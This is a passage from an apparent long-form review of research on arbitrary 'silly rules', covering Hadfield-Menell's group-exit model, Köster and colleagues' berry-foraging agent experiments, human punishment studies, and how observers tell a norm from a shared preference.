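One example is the Awá, a small group of hunter-gatherers in Brazil. *Ontology of the self and material culture* (Hernando, Politis and González Ruibal, 2010) describes how Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. Each arrow is between 1.4 and 1.7 metres long, depending on its owner's height. The men use only dark feathers, and they smoke the shaft, point and feathers over a grill. They then either keep the arrows warm in smoke or bundle them in the rafters of a hut. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun.

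Suppose a robot has to learn arrow-making by watching these men. If it uses inverse reinforcement learning, it may infer that the goal is an arrow that flies straight, and copy only the steps that serve this goal. It might smoke the shaft, because that may harden and straighten the wood. It probably wouldn't smoke the feathers or keep hundreds of spare arrows warm.

The robot's arrows would work, but the Awá would object to them. Bright feathers belong on the headbands and bracelets that women make for men to wear in rituals, and the Awá associate them with spirits and ancestors. One man in the village does use bright feathers on his arrows, which are 2.3 metres long. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialize with the rest of the village.

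Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take the mockery as evidence that the Awá have rules about arrows and not just habits. The evidence is reasonable, but it concerns one man. The ethnographers call his arrows "another sign" that he is losing his "Awá-ness", which suggests that the villagers may have had other reasons to avoid him.

A rule is "silly" if following or breaking it has no material effect on other people. A speed limit is an important rule because drivers who keep to it make everyone else on the road safer. A rule requiring head coverings is silly in this sense because a bare head does onlookers no material harm, though it may offend them and they may punish it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the word "silly" to shock, and they stress that the people who follow such rules don't find them silly.

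### A group whose members can leave

Their model builds on Hadfield and Weingast's theory, in which a group depends on bystanders to punish. Each member of the group is either a punisher, who always acts against a violation, or a non-punisher, who never does. Every round goes as follows:

1. Each member decides whether to stay. Anyone who leaves gets a payoff of zero from then on.
2. Those who stay pair off at random, and chance picks the rule that governs each pair's interaction.
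3. Punishers signal that they would punish a violation, which costs them an amount *c*. Everyone sees the signals.
4. Chance makes one member of the pair the potential victim and the other the bystander.
5. A third person, the "scofflaw", obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise.

The victim gains *R* when the scofflaw obeys an important rule and loses *R* when he breaks it, but gains and loses nothing if the rule is silly. The scofflaw is an outsider, so the members never break the rules themselves.

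This is a different learning problem from the ones that Tan and Ong or Oldenburg and Tan studied. The members know from the start what all the rules are, which are silly and what every outcome is worth. They only have to learn how many of the other members are punishers.

A group might have one rule against theft and another against bare heads. If a member finds that a bystander would object to a bare head, she learns, without risking her property, that this person is a punisher who would also object to theft. The argument depends on the same people enforcing both rules. If some people cared only about hats and others only about theft, knowing that a bystander objects to bare heads would not help her predict his response to theft.

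### More evidence at the same risk

The density *d* is the share of interactions that a silly rule governs, so nine in ten are silly when *d* is 0.9. A fair comparison between groups must keep the important interactions equally valuable at every density, which is the purpose of the first of the model's two propositions.

The difficulty comes from discounting. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, each interaction counts for 90% as much as the one before. If nine silly interactions came between every two important ones, the important ones would be further apart and would lose most of their value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore adjust the discount factor:

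γ_d = 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and *d* = 0.9, this gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. In a group without silly rules, the weights on all present and future interactions add up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. In the dense group, they add up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100, but only a tenth of that weight, again 10, falls on important interactions.

The adjustment effectively assumes that silly interactions are added to the same stretch of time without displacing anything. That seems reasonable for a rule about greetings, but less so for one that takes up hours of the day.

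The second proposition concerns the value of perfect information, which is how much more a member could expect to earn if she knew the true share of punishers. When signalling is free, this value falls to zero as *d* approaches 1, because she can find out the share for herself at almost no risk.

In the proof, she follows a simple plan. She stays for 1 ÷ √(1 − *d*) interactions, whatever happens, and then decides permanently whether to leave. If *d* is 0.99, she stays for 10 interactions, of which 0.1 are important on average. If *d* is 0.9999, she stays for 100, of which 0.01 are important on average. As *d* rises, she sees more of her fellow members, while the expected number of risky interactions falls towards zero. In the limit, she decides with full knowledge and has lost nothing by waiting. The best possible plan must do at least as well as this one, so it closes the gap too.

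The proposition shows that a member would rather be in a group with many silly rules if those rules imposed no burden. Real rules always impose some burden, so the result is weaker than the paper's title might suggest.

### One bad encounter

The model represents a member's belief with two numbers, which work like counts of the punishers and non-punishers she has already met. Her estimate of the share of punishers is the first number divided by the sum of both. If the numbers are 1.2 and 0.8, her estimate is 1.2 ÷ 2, or 0.6. If the next bystander turns out to be a non-punisher, the second number rises to 1.8, and her estimate falls to 1.2 ÷ 3, or 0.4.

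In the simulations a victim gains or loses 1, so when signalling is free, the group is worth belonging to only if more than half of its members are punishers. One encounter with a non-punisher is therefore enough to change her estimate so that the group no longer seems worth belonging to. A member who started with counts of 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers would also estimate the share of punishers at 0.6, but she would have to meet eleven non-punishers in a row before her estimate fell below a half.

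The shaken member might want to observe a few more interactions before giving up. At an estimate of 0.4, she expects to lose 0.2 each time she is the victim. She is the victim half the time, so if all the rules are important, she expects to lose 0.1 per interaction. If nine interactions in ten involve silly rules, the expected loss from one more is 0.01.

A member of the dense group also gets more evidence in the same time. Suppose the true share of punishers is 0.6. Four in ten members will meet a non-punisher in their first encounter. In the time a member of a group with only important rules has one encounter, a member of the dense group has ten. After those ten, the chance that her estimate is below a half is about 17%.

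### Stable groups, false alarms and real collapses

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 members to see what happens when members have to give something up to signal. Each timestep had one group interaction when there were no silly rules and ten when *d* was 0.9.

The first simulations used a stable group, in which 60% of the members are punishers and everyone begins with the confident belief of 30 to 20. Silly rules only harmed this group. With a signalling cost of 0.02, the densest groups collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest silly rules kept their size throughout. An important interaction is worth 0.1 on average to a member of such a group, but at a density of 0.9 a punisher has to signal ten times for each one, which costs 0.2. At lower signalling costs, denser groups began to survive.

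The next simulation tested a false alarm, in which the share of punishers stayed at 60% but members' beliefs dropped to 1.2 and 0.8, as they might after a rumour or a wave of immigration. When signalling reduced members' rewards only slightly, about 75% of the groups with *d* = 0.9 still existed after 250 timesteps, with an average population of 50. Groups with fewer silly rules survived less often, and those that did survive lost most of their members before stabilising.

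Even among the dense groups, a quarter disappeared because of a mistaken belief. Survival is a weak measure of success, because a group counts as surviving even if only two people are left.

In the last set of simulations, members' beliefs about the share of punishers fell as before, but the actual share fell too, to 40%, which was low enough that members would do better to leave. The dense groups had mostly collapsed after a few timesteps, while the others took much longer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this faster collapse adaptability, because members waste less time in a group that can't protect them.

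That name makes sense if people have somewhere else to go. The model gives everyone who leaves a safe payoff of zero, but people who leave a village or a country often do much worse. The model's members also can't repair the group. Someone who notices that enforcement has weakened can't start punishing or persuade a neighbour to. In a real community, the same good information that lets people escape might prompt them to act.

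It also isn't clear that the rules have to be silly to have these effects. Members benefit from having many low-stakes chances to see who would punish violations. A rule with small stakes, such as one about queueing, would also provide such chances, and a public record of punishments like the one Vinitsky and colleagues gave their agents would make many of these chances unnecessary. Silly rules have the advantage that a group can add as many as it likes.

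### What a learner could get wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think an AI system should represent the difference between important rules and silly ones, and they describe two mistakes it might otherwise make. The first is misjudging which rules carry over to another country. Important rules serve similar purposes everywhere, so they should vary between places only when there is some cause, whereas silly rules can vary for any reason or none. A system that lumped them together would overestimate the chance that a new country has a familiar dress code and underestimate the chance that it has a rule against dangerous driving.

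The second mistake matters when a system can't comply with every rule. It should give up the silly rules first, but a robot that treats every enforced rule as equally valuable would cut corners on all of them equally, and might compromise safety somewhat to keep following a rule about feathers.

This advice is good but hard to follow from observation alone. A robot watching the Awá sees the same mockery whether or not the rule protects anyone, so it needs another way to judge what harm a violation does.

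Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ask what happens when machines join a group and ignore its silly rules. If half the cars on a motorway drive themselves and never react to a breach of etiquette, human drivers get fewer chances to see whether anyone still enforces rules. But if a machine enforced every such rule automatically, the rules might lose their value as a signal about people. They leave both questions open.

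### Poisonous berries and a harmless taboo

The agents in that model know the rules and can punish without any training. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied agents that have to learn both. These agents are neural networks that see coloured pixels and at first act at random. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) is an early version of the same work.

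Groups of eight agents, drawn from a population of 12, forage for berries in a simulated field for 1,000 steps. The berries come in 24 colours and are so plentiful that the agents don't have to compete for them. Each berry is worth 4 points. Pink berries are poisonous, but the poison takes 100 steps to act, after which every berry the agent eats is worth only 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it has trouble connecting the loss with the pink one, which researchers call a credit assignment problem.

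A taboo can make the connection easier to learn. An agent that eats a taboo berry immediately changes colour, and the other agents can see this mark but the agent itself can't. Any agent can fire a punishing beam at another, in which case the target loses 35 points and the shooter loses 20. If the target is marked, the shooter also collects 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappears. The group therefore loses 20 points in total when the target is marked, and 55 when it isn't.

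Köster and colleagues compared three conditions: one with no taboo, one where only the poisonous berry was taboo, and one where the poisonous berry and one harmless colour of berry were taboo. They trained 15 separate populations in each of the two conditions with taboos.

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With one, they learned in a fixed order. They first stopped shooting at unmarked neighbours, as such shots benefit nobody. Then they got better at hitting marked ones, and successful punishments rose. Punishments later fell because agents had begun to avoid the taboo berries. After this early learning, groups with taboos earned more in total than groups without, even after subtracting the losses from punishment.

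The harmless taboo sped this up. At first, agents in the third condition ate more taboo berries than agents in the second, since there were twice as many to eat, and they punished each other more. Later they ate fewer taboo berries in total and spent less time poisoned. Köster and colleagues divided the training into ten periods and found that groups with the extra taboo earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth. The difference in the sixth is not significant after correcting for ten comparisons.

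The benefit to the group's earnings is therefore temporary. *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), a manuscript of the same study, suggests two reasons. The harmless taboo continues to reduce earnings after agents have stopped learning from it, and agents may avoid poison clumsily, for instance by moving more slowly. The manuscript calls such losses "a strong counterweight" to the usefulness of silly rules in the real world, a caution missing from the published abstract.

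### Why a pointless taboo helps them learn

Köster and colleagues base their explanation on a difference between enforcing a rule and obeying it. To punish, an agent has to notice a marked neighbour, chase it and aim, and these skills are the same whichever berry the neighbour ate. Complying means recognising a particular berry and leaving it alone, which the agent must learn separately for every taboo. It can learn this only if punishment comes quickly and reliably, which requires skilled punishers.

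If untrained agents eat all 24 colours equally often, one berry in 24 marks the eater when there is one taboo, and one in 12 does when there are two. Adding the harmless taboo therefore doubles the agents' chances to practise punishing. Each punishment lowers the group's score by as much as five healthy berries raise it. But a poisoned agent loses 3 points on every berry it eats afterwards, so preventing one poisoning makes up for one punishment within seven berries.

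Köster and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing populations. In the condition with one taboo, populations that punished more in the first fifth of training spent much less time poisoned in the second fifth (a correlation of −0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and could easily be due to chance. This may be because those populations all punished a lot and were rarely poisoned, so they differed little from one another.

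They also took agents out of the game at various points in training and put each in an empty room with a single object for up to 30 steps. Agents trained with the extra, harmless taboo were quicker to shoot a marked player and more reluctant to approach the poisonous berry. The test separates what each agent had learned from the effects of its neighbours' behaviour, but it doesn't prove that practice in punishing caused the avoidance. A sharper test would be to supply each population with agents that were already expert punishers. If practice in punishing is the explanation, the harmless taboo should then no longer help.

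The word "important" also means different things in the two studies. In the 2018 model, obeying an important rule benefits someone else. In the berry game, food is plentiful and an agent that eats poison harms only itself, so both taboos would be silly under the earlier definition. Köster and colleagues use "silly" for rules with no direct effect on anyone's welfare, including the rule-follower's. Their agents learn from punishment to avoid their own mistakes, and the experiment doesn't test whether a silly rule also helps protect others from harm.

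### Information or practice

The two studies often appear together, but their arguments differ. In the 2018 model, silly rules help members learn who would punish. Members already know how to punish, and their skill never changes. In the berry game, agents learn how to punish through practice with silly rules. Every agent gets the same reward for hitting a marked neighbour, so there are no punisher and non-punisher types to tell apart.

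If a silly rule helps by training people, its benefit should end once everyone has had enough practice, which fits the temporary advantage in the berry game. If it helps by giving them information, it could help again each time something shakes their confidence, because information goes out of date. Training also requires violations. The harmless taboo helps the berry-eaters because they keep breaking it early on, whereas members of the 2018 groups learn from a punisher's signal even when the scofflaw obeys.

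If silly rules help a group mainly by providing information, a long-settled community with no reason for doubt should be able to drop some of them safely. The stable groups in the simulations would have done better with fewer of them. If the rules help mainly by giving people practice, they should matter most to those who are new to enforcement, such as children.

Older explanations need neither mechanism. Silly rules may be low-effort markers of group membership, which help people recognise those they can cooperate with. Or they may survive because people can't tell which of their customs are useful. In some cultures that live on maize, people soak it in an alkaline solution, often without knowing that this prevents long-term harm to their health. Children seem prepared for this, since they copy even the irrelevant parts of what adults do and treat them as the right way to do things.

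Köster and colleagues accept that these explanations account for part of the pattern but doubt that they account for all of it, because a society could save effort by keeping fewer pointless rules. That objection is weaker than it looks, because a society that doesn't know which of its rules are pointless can't safely drop any of them. A robot that cut the Awá's arrow-making down to the steps it understood would do the same to their preparation of maize, and people would fall ill. A society may have to keep some silly rules in order to keep useful ones that nobody understands.

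### The price of pointless rules

Both models work only if silly rules take little time or effort, and the Awá's seem to take a lot. Four hours a day is a large part of anyone's working life, even if some of that time goes into arrows that the men use. The 2018 model doesn't account well for this time. Its parameter *c* covers the effort of signalling that one would punish, and because only outsiders can choose to break a rule, members lose nothing by following it. Adding the hours of smoking and repairing to *c* would make the Awá more like the groups that collapsed, which had a high density of silly rules and a high *c*.

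The burden of silly rules also falls unevenly. In the model as described, only punishers lose anything by signalling, so they have the stronger reason to leave when that burden becomes too great. Their departure would leave the remaining members less protected. Members don't account for this because they treat the share of punishers as fixed even as people leave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this simplification, which they made to keep the agents' calculations manageable.

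A more troubling objection is that the benefits don't depend on the rule being harmless. In 1992, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued that punishment can sustain cooperation "or anything else" in sizable groups, and people in laboratory games have since used punishment to sustain contributions that left their own group poorer. People could see who is willing to punish just as clearly with a cruel rule as with a rule about feathers, and they would get just as much practice.

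Many real silly rules are a burden to some people but not to others. One example in the 2021 manuscript is handedness. Whether someone uses their left hand rarely matters to anyone else, but many cultures have treated the left hand as a sign of weakness or evil. A rule against using it is silly by the definition, and right-handed people can follow it without effort. Left-handed people are burdened by it every day, so a group's average payoff could rise while one member in ten was worse off. Neither study looks at how the burden is distributed, since both measure a group's success by its size or total earnings.

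The models also rely on the assumption that someone will punish. Köster and colleagues say they have not shown that punishment would evolve, because they gave their agents a large reward for punishing and chose the taboo berries in advance. They add that higher payoffs in groups with silly rules don't show that the rules arose for that reason. To establish that, one would have to show that the benefit to the group outweighs the advantage to individuals who ignore the rules. Useless norms can appear without having any function, as they did among Oldenburg and Tan's agents.

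### Do people who enforce small rules enforce large ones?

Research on human punishment bears on several of the assumptions, though most of it was designed to answer other questions. The most important assumption is that willingness to punish carries over from one rule to another. Comparisons between "tight" cultures, which have strong norms and sanctions of many kinds, and "loose" ones provide some support for this. If groups that are strict about dress tend to be strict about everything else, a visitor can learn something about how strictly a group enforces its other rules from its dress code.

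Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, tested this kind of carry-over more directly. They asked 314 people in Quebec how they would react to 17 violations, such as swearing at a children's daycare centre. Participants could do nothing, gossip about the offender, avoid them, or make a cutting remark. They then guessed how other people had responded to 22 different violations and saw the real answers, which the researchers had selected so that one form of punishment dominated. When participants returned to the original 17, they chose that form more often than before.

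People therefore seem to draw general conclusions about enforcement from particular cases, as both models require. But the result counts against the assumption that types are fixed. In the 2018 model, watching others changes a member's estimate of how many punishers there are, but not whether she is one. If watching also changes how people punish, silly rules might help a group more than the model predicts, because each visible reprimand could recruit more enforcers. They might also do more harm, because people who see one violation ignored could learn to ignore later ones.

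Désilets and colleagues also found that before seeing anyone else's answers, participants chose to do nothing 73% of the time. A group that reacted that rarely would be far below the model's break-even point of one half. However, the model has only one bystander per violation, and a real street may have several. If five people are watching and each independently has a 27% chance of reacting, the chance that at least one does is 79%. The data also come from a questionnaire answered mostly by well-educated women, and people don't always do what they expect to.

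In a field experiment in public places, Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016, *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*) found that bystanders were no more likely to punish a serious violation than a minor one, either by confronting the violator or by withholding help. The model needs the *same people* to enforce both kinds of rule. Equal averages don't establish that, although they seem to suggest, in line with the theory, that the response to small offences is a fair guide to the response to large ones.

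Balafoutas and colleagues also found that people worried more about retaliation when the violation was more severe. Someone willing to frown at a bare head may therefore say nothing to a thief. In the 2018 model, signalling is equally burdensome for every rule and always honest. If enforcing the important rules is more dangerous, a group could be very strict about hats and still offer little protection against theft. Its silly rules would then make it look safer than it is.

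### What obedience reveals

A newcomer to a real group sees obedience more often than punishment. In the model, she can infer a lot about punishment from obedience, because scofflaws obey only when the bystander is a punisher. Real people often obey even when nobody is there to punish them. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo ran online experiments with 14,034 participants. In the baseline experiments, 55% to 70% of participants followed an arbitrary rule that cost them money, although they were anonymous and alone and breaking it would have hurt nobody.

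This makes obedience to a silly rule a fairly weak sign that anyone would enforce it. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 60% chance that a bystander is a punisher. In the model, seeing a scofflaw obey would make her certain that the bystander is one. If 60% of people would have obeyed anyway, seeing someone obey raises the probability only to about 71%. A violation that nobody objects to is much more informative, but in an obedient group she may wait a long time to see one.

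The model avoids this problem by having punishers announce themselves beforehand. Real people sometimes signal their views in advance by gossiping or complaining about the young. But these signals are rarely as clear as the model's, and the people who complain most don't always punish anyone.

The findings of Gächter and colleagues also raise the question of whether silly rules need much enforcement. If most people will follow a pointless rule out of respect for rules, a group can maintain it with little effort, which supports the argument for such rules. But there would also be few violations, and so little of the practice that helped the agents in the berry game.

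None of these human studies tested whether adding a silly rule to a group made its important rules hold up better, so the direct evidence for both mechanisms comes from simulations. Later work has tended to repeat the conclusion without testing it. *Reading the Room*, from October 2026, describes arbitrary norms as important for stabilizing social order, citing the 2018 study among others. Its experiments use 48 silly norms because they can't have appeared in a language model's training data, not to test whether they stabilise a group. One of these norms is to replace the word "because" with "brimble".

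Researchers could design a test with people without much difficulty, using a laboratory game in which players depend on each other to punish cheating and can leave for a fixed payment. Some groups would also have a rule about something irrelevant, such as the colour of their counters. The researchers could then make everyone doubt whether the others still punish, and compare how many players stay in groups with and without the rule.

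## Whether behaviour can reveal a norm or only a common preference

If everyone in a cafeteria returns their tray, they may share a norm, where people expect it of each other, or only a preference for clear tables. The traveller avoided this difficulty in her earlier calculation by assuming that only 30% of diners would return their trays without a norm. In a country of tidy people, that figure would be much higher.

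Suppose she thinks 90% of diners would return their trays under a norm, and 90% would also do so if they merely shared a taste for it. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between the two explanations by the ratio of the probabilities they give to each observation. That ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1 for a returned tray and 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1 for an abandoned one, so if she starts with even odds, she will still have even odds after a million diners. Statisticians call this an identification problem. More data of the same kind can't settle the question, because both explanations predict the same data.

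Then an onlooker scolds a diner who has left a tray. Suppose this happens to 30% of diners who leave trays if there is a norm, and to 3% if there is only a shared taste. The scolding is ten times more likely under the norm, so the odds go from 1:1 to 10:1, and her belief in the norm rises from 50% to 91%.

Each time a diner leaves a tray and nobody objects, the odds of a norm are multiplied by 0.70 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.72, so it takes about seven silences to cancel one scolding. She would have to watch about seventy diners to see seven abandoned trays. If everybody returned their trays, she would have no scoldings or silences to learn from.

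### What a scolding is worth

The tenfold ratio depends on which preference people share. People who enjoy the walk to the rack have no reason to care about a stranger's tray, but people who like a tidy room do. If the shared preference is for a tidy room, a scolding is therefore much weaker evidence of a norm, as in the traveller's first calculation.

*The emergence of human prosociality* (2014), a review of research on children, points out that following a norm doesn't show whether someone is committed to it or only wants to avoid sanctions. Enforcement by an observer whom the violation doesn't affect is better evidence of commitment. A complaint from a diner who needs the table is therefore weaker evidence than one from a diner already seated across the room.

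Observers also use a punishment to judge the person who imposes it, as Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) found in three experiments with 1,254 people, reported in *What people learn from punishment*. Participants considered authorities who punished someone in a hypothetical society. According to MIT's *Learning from punishment*, the researchers asked them, before and after they saw the punishment, how wrong the act was, how much the authority cared about justice, how selfish the authority was, and whether it was biased for or against the person it punished. Participants' initial beliefs affected how much their answers changed.

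An observer who already distrusts an authority can attribute the punishment to bias and learn little about the act. In Radkani and colleagues' model, people who see the same punishment can end up disagreeing more than they did before. Their experiments concerned authorities, but the same reasoning applies to fellow diners. If the traveller knew that the two diners had quarrelled that morning, she should give the scolding much less weight.

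### Other evidence that could separate them

One possible test is whether people still comply when complying becomes harder. If the cafeteria moved the tray rack to another floor, people with only a mild preference for clear tables would soon stop returning their trays. But the traveller can always suppose a stronger preference, just as a strong enough dislike of the short route through the park would explain the walkers' detours almost as well as a ban would.

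Experimenters can largely avoid confusing a norm with a common preference by using a rule that nobody could have a taste for. Gächter and colleagues did this in their online experiments, which distinguished four possible causes of conformity: respect for rules, outside incentives, social expectations, and concern for other people. Their design left little room for incentives or concern for others, so the main remaining explanations were respect for rules and social expectations. Lucas Molleman, one of the researchers, says in the University of Amsterdam's *Why we follow rules even when no one's watching* (2025) that both play a part. A traveller observing a cafeteria can't impose an invented rule, so she has to study customs that people might follow because they enjoy them.

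An observer could watch what people do when they think nobody is looking. If diners return their trays when the cafeteria is busy but abandon them when it is empty, a taste for returning trays can't be the whole explanation. If they still return them when it is empty, the observer learns less, because both people who like clear tables and people who have internalised the norm would do that.

She could also compare groups. If people return their trays on one side of a border and leave them on the other, a shared taste could explain the difference only if it changed abruptly at the border. Duke University's *How Cultural Norms Shape Childhood Development* describes a study of more than 400 children in five societies, including Uganda and the Shuar communities of Ecuador. The study found that cooperation develops differently according to local norms. But growing up in a society can shape a child's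 tastes as well as teach the local norms, so a difference between societies doesn't by itself show which is responsible.

People who move between groups are more informative, because tastes seldom change within a few hours. Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025), in *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, report that children changed their behaviour after a brief exposure to a new setting. Within a group, people become less willing to follow a rule as more of their peers break it, according to the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods' *If others abide by the rule, I follow suit* (2021). Bicchieri's liking for mint toothpaste doesn't depend on what her neighbours do, though a liking for fashionable shoes might.

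Excuses also suggest a norm. A diner who says "Sorry, I'll miss my train" as he leaves his tray behind treats this as needing justification. People don't usually apologise for lacking a preference, but they do apologise for disregarding someone else's, so the excuse is better evidence of a norm when he offers it to a stranger than to a friend he knows is tidy.

The answer may also differ between diners. *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* (2022) argues that the mechanisms behind norms probably vary across norms and individuals. One diner may fear a scolding, another may think that leaving a tray is wrong, and a third may like the walk. If so, no single test will identify a norm in everyone who follows it.

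### What people infer from trays and litter

Tan and Ong used two stories to test how people interpret this kind of evidence, one about an abandoned tray (an obligation) and one about dropped litter (a prohibition). About 50 people per story judged how likely the norm and the desires were, given what the characters did. Other participants had supplied the numbers for the models by judging, among other things, how a norm would change the characters' desires and actions.

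The three models that include both norms and desires differ in how a norm works. In the first, which Tan and Ong favour, it acts on both desires and actions. In the second, it acts on actions alone, which they liken to Kant's distinction between desire and duty. In the third, it acts only through desires, which corresponds to David Hume's view that desires are the sole motives for action. Story by story, the correlations with participants' judgements were:

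| Model | Tray | Litter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm acts on desires and actions | 0.944 | 0.934 | 0.939 |
| Norm acts on actions alone | 0.974 | 0.887 | 0.931 |
| Norm acts through desires alone | 0.981 | 0.828 | 0.905 |
| Desires without a norm | 0.944 | 0.772 | 0.858 |
| Norm without desires | 0.384 | 0.461 | 0.423 |

In the tray story, the model in which norms work only through desires predicted best, and a model with no norm at all did as well as the one Tan and Ong preferred. They call these results hard to interpret and suggest that participants differed too much in how they think about norms for the averages to distinguish the models.

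The tie may be less damaging than it looks. A model without a norm has no variable for answering questions about whether a norm exists, and Tan and Ong don't say how they scored it on those questions. If they scored it only on questions about desires, it had an easier test. The differences between the three full models are also small, given that each correlation seems to be based on about eight average judgements.

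In the litter story, the preferred model did best. When the pedestrian drops the paper, the desires-only route treats this mostly as evidence of a wish to drop it, so it lowers the probability of the norm less than participants did. Tan and Ong suggest that prohibitions separate the models better because they tend to conflict with what people want.

The stronger evidence comes from the questions about the causes themselves. In both stories, participants thought the characters' desires would differ depending on whether the norm existed, which counts against the second model. They also thought the norm would change what a character did even when the character's desire stayed the same, which counts against the third. These judgements consistently favour a model in which the norm affects behaviour both directly and through desires. But the questions named the norm and asked participants to suppose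 that it did or didn't exist, so participants may have assumed that it was supposed to make a difference. The experiment shows that people can reason about a norm as something separate from desires, but not how often they do so unprompted.

It also leaves out the hypothesis of a common taste, which causes the trouble in the cafeteria. In all three full models, each character has their own desire, and the norm is the only cause the two characters share. In the third model, the norm only shifts what everybody wants, and renaming it "the local taste for tidiness" wouldn't change any of the predictions.

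Tan and Ong also mention as a limitation that many participants were sure of both norms before reading what anyone did. They recommend repeating the experiment in a more alien environment, where people have no idea what the norms might be.

### How widely a rule applies

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, told 480 adults about an invented island with roughly 100 inhabitants, divided into Hibbles and Glerks. About a third of each group wore ribbons. Participants then watched a video in which four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, were each identified as breaking a rule by wearing one. They had to decide whether the rule also applied to the other group.

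The answer should depend on how big the first group is. Suppose the group makes up 20% of the population. If the rule covers everyone and the offenders in the video are picked at random, the chance that all four come from that group is 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625. If the rule covers only that group, the chance is 1. Someone who starts out thinking the two rules equally likely should therefore be almost certain that the rule covers only that group. If the group makes up 80% of the population, the chance under a rule for everyone is 41%, so the same four offenders are much weaker evidence that the rule covers only that group.

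Participants followed this pattern, but they were much readier to choose a wide rule than the calculation recommends:

| Share of island in the offenders' group | Calculation extends the rule | Adults extended the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |

People therefore seem to start by assuming that rules apply broadly. Partington and colleagues also tested 120 children. When the offenders came from the small group, 5- and 6-year-olds extended the rule 66% of the time and 7- and 8-year-olds 38%.

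The problem is easier on the island than in the cafeteria, because the participants knew that there were rules and heard which acts broke them. They only had to infer the rules' scope. But that inference depends on how the examples were selected. In a town where the police stop only young people for drinking in the park, a newcomer who assumed that the people stopped were a random sample of offenders would conclude that older people are allowed to drink there. But the rule might cover everyone, and the police might be enforcing it unfairly.

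Oldenburg and Tan's agents assume shared normativity, which is a stronger version of the participants' starting assumption. The agents never have to work out whom a norm covers unless the rule includes a role.

### Norms that children find in a single act

Children also seem to expect norms to apply to more people than preferences do. In *Is it personal or is it social?*, Flanagan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) showed 420 preschoolers in the United States and China a person's actions and asked what someone new would do. The researchers described the actions as showing what the person liked, what an object was called, what it was for, or how to play a game. Children generalised most from names and least from preferences, with object functions and game rules in between.

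This expectation would help a learner in the cafeteria, but it isn't absolute. When preschoolers saw one person choose certain objects, they took the choice as that person's own preference. *When Choices Are Not Personal*, by Diesendruck, Salzer and colleagues, found that when two people made the same choice, children expected others of the same kind to share it, but not people of a different kind. Children can therefore attribute a preference to a group, and a group preference is the explanation that competes with a norm when everybody returns their trays.

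Children also act differently depending on whether an adult or another child presents a choice to them as a norm or as a preference. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, asked 104 children aged three and a half to help set up a tea party. The children chose the items they liked, then heard someone recommend others, either as what people conventionally use or as what the speaker preferred. They gave up their own choice more often for the convention, even when the speaker was another child. Older children make a similar distinction about their own conduct. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (2026) recounts that German 6- to 9-year-olds were more likely to share when an experimenter said they could share as they thought they ought to than when the experimenter said they could share as they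 wished.

In these studies, words helped children tell norms from preferences. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) removed those verbal cues. In its second experiment, 48 three-year-olds watched an adult rummage in a rubbish bag, laugh at the contents, and do something pointless with them, such as pushing a damaged snail shell along with a piece of wood. A puppet that had been "asleep" then used the same objects in a different way to get much the same result.

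Each child had four chances to protest. On average, children protested 0.94 times if the adult had demonstrated the action to them, 0.81 times if they had happened to see the adult do it on purpose, and 0.19 times if the adult had done it by accident. An earlier version with ordinary tools produced the same pattern, with averages of 1.56, 1.13 and 0.38.

Schmidt and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds are "promiscuous normativists", who find norms where there are none. The children did care whether the adult had acted intentionally, but most of them did not object to most of the puppet's departures from the first method. The researchers also counted both "You should not do it this way!" and "Push it with this one!" as protest, though the second could express a rule or just a wish to see the first method again. They were trying to infer a norm in the child's mind from the child's behaviour,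 so they faced a version of the same identification problem.

Even infants may connect doing what others do with approval. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, measured the pupils of 11-month-olds, because pupils widen with surprise. The infants seemed surprised when a group rejected someone who had behaved like the others, or welcomed someone who hadn't. *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously* (Wolf, Iva and colleagues, 2026) reports that by preschool age, children also enforce norms they have made up themselves.

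These findings help explain how people learn norms so quickly, but they don't show that behaviour contains enough information to identify a norm. The three-year-olds inferred a rule from one act by assuming most of the rule themselves. A learner that does this will infer a norm whether or not one exists, much as the simulated newcomer in the orchard adopted many rules that nobody held.

### Conformity that hides what people want

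Members of a group can also be wrong about what the others want, which psychologists call "pluralistic ignorance". In one well-known example, college students think most of their fellow students enjoy heavy drinking, when only a few do. Students who drink to fit in then give the others more reason to believe that most enjoy it.

Chen, Bosse and Woensdregt (2024), in *Social norms as an interactive process*, simulated this with 50 agents, who fall into five equal groups according to how much they truly like to drink. An agent's behaviour is a mixture of its own desire and its impression of what people in general want:

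P(action) = (1 − *c*) × own desire + *c* × perceived norm

The parameter *c* sets how strongly agents conform. At 0.2, agents mostly follow their own drinking preferences, and at 0.8 they mostly follow what they think others prefer. After each encounter, an agent infers what the other wants and updates its beliefs about the population.

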